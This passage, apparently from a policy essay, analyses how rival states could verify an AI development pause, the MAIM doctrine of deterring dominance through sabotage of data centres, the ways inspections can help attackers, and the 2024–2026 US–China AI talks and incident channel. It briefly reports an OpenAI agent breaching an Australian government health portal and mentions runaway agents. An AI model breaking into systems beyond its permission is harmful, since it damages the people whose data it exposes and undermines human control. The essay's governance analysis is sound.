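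A rival that knows this has little to fear from a single finding. One finding would be convincing enough only if false findings occurred about once every 220 years. In practice the leader would ask for a closer inspection, which would use up part of the response window.

The game also treats being overtaken as losing, but Gan points out that this doesn't follow from the simulation. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for all 36 months, the follower passes the leader's frozen models. It then has nobody ahead of it to copy, and its own research runs at about an eighth of the leader's speed. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists first, at month 39.6. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead, such as attack the leader's networks.

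Cooperation is harder to sustain between countries that start level, because a secret advance puts the cheat ahead on the first day. If any lead is enough to gain something lasting, no amount of monitoring will deter the cheat. If it needs a twelve-month lead, cooperation is supportable to month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation is never supportable at the original cost of monitoring. This gives some reason to doubt that China and the United States will find it easier to agree once they are equals.

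### Threatening sabotage instead

An agreement can make a rival expect a response, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time and is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their proposal is called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to build AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage is meant to deter any state from trying.

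They see this more as a description of where the great powers already stand than as a plan, because data centres are fairly easy to sabotage. A rival could start by spying and covertly spoiling training runs, then move on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally to physical attack. To keep the threat stable, they suggest that states make clear which steps would follow which provocations, and build data centres away from cities.

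The threat depends on warning even more than an agreement does, because nobody has promised to let inspectors in. Hendrycks and his co-authors most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves quickly. Satellites can find a data centre big enough for it but can't show what the chips are doing, so a rival would need people or software inside the project.

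The rival would also have to know early. Suppose a recursion needs twelve months to produce a decisive lead, and the rival needs two months to confirm the report, decide and act. The rival then has ten months to notice the recursion. If the recursion needs only three months, the rival has one month to notice it. This example assumes that saboteurs already have access to the right computers, which can take years to arrange.

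Sabotage may also fail. In Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of being found and answered in time was enough to deter. If the response is sabotage that works only half the time, and success leaves the target no better off than in an open race, that chance has to be 64 percent. The effects of successful sabotage may also be temporary. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have built, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. Once a project has finished training a model, it can keep copies elsewhere, so the saboteur would have to disable the chips that run it.

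Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to see a dangerous project coming. They might miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and attack it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a serious attempt would need very large computing clusters and many people, which would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence service.

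The reply is fairly convincing about whether a project exists but weaker about how far the project has got, which a state would need to know before choosing between a protest and an attack. AI companies already use AI in their research and use more of it every year, so a recursion is unlikely to have a clear starting date.

Another objection is that a state can't avoid crossing a red line that nobody has defined, and its rivals may each define it differently. Defenders of MAIM answer that deterrence has often worked with vague lines, since a state that doesn't know where the limit is may stay well clear of it. That seems right for a cautious government, but one that thinks it is about to lose the race might push on until a rival responded.

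Some analysts, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubt that threats of this kind would be stable. Attacks on data centres could start a war, and fear of attack gives every state a reason to hide, harden and disperse its projects, which would make those projects harder to observe. The usual reply is that a state could begin with covert, limited sabotage. Small attacks are less likely to start a war, but also less likely to stop a project that the rival government thinks vital.

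Nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to how warning works under MAIM. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on its judgement of what a rival's research will lead to. Any false alarm could therefore lead to an unprovoked attack. RAND's rideout strategy, which relies on resilience, avoids that problem.

### When inspection helps an attacker

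Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why states so often refuse inspections even when they would gain from an agreement. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but they may then also learn where its forces are, how it protects them and what it can't defend. An agreement is possible only if some level of access gives enough assurance without helping an enemy too much, and Coe and Vaynman argue that no such level exists in most arms races.

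One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons that year but obstructed the inspectors who could have confirmed it. Saddam Hussein had reason to fear what the inspectors would learn about his security services, and American intelligence did use the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and the services' buildings were among the targets. The United States invaded in 2003, partly over weapons that no longer existed.

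Cold War negotiators could sometimes rely on satellites, which let each side count the other's missile silos without sending anyone to inspect them. To verify an AI pause, inspectors would have to establish what a data centre's chips were computing, which would probably require access to the building, its records and some of its software.

Gan's model includes the money spent on monitoring but not this danger. At the start, pausing is worth 1.64 after paying for monitoring and racing is worth 1.0, so either country would refuse the agreement if it valued the security it would lose to inspections at more than 0.64. By month 18, that margin is 0.04. Inspectors could also carry research methods home, which would speed up diffusion and shorten the response window that the inspections were meant to protect.

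The problem is worse if both sides are also threatening sabotage. An inspection plan would start from a list of every large data centre, with its power supply and security arrangements, and the same list would be very useful to a saboteur. A state that takes MAIM seriously therefore has a good reason to refuse the inspections that would make sabotage unnecessary. Narrower reports would help, for instance if inspectors told the other government only whether a site had broken the rules, but that government would have to trust the inspectors.

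### The US–China channel so far

The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents, but they are far from inspecting each other's data centres.

The first attempt at talks between the United States and China, in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to people who were there, the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan as saying that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". But in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

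In September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ in small ways. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

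The announcement left out most of the details a channel would need to work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no start date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, which left Iklé's question open even for accidents.

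Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Australia has reported a break-in of this kind, saying that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

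Such alerts could remove most of the detection delay after an accident, because the country where it began would report it. They might also stop a government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. They would not reveal a secret advance, because a country cheating on a pause would not report itself.

Bessent, who leads the American side, set out slightly larger aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control and guard against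 its safety risks (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the summit includes the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Monitoring would be very hard, because an inspector who watched an officer approve a target could not tell whether the officer had thought about it or simply accepted the machine's advice.

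The chip dispute continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China threatened countermeasures. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next round of talks for 27 November. On 24 November, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could start on such requirements at home without letting in the other's inspectors.
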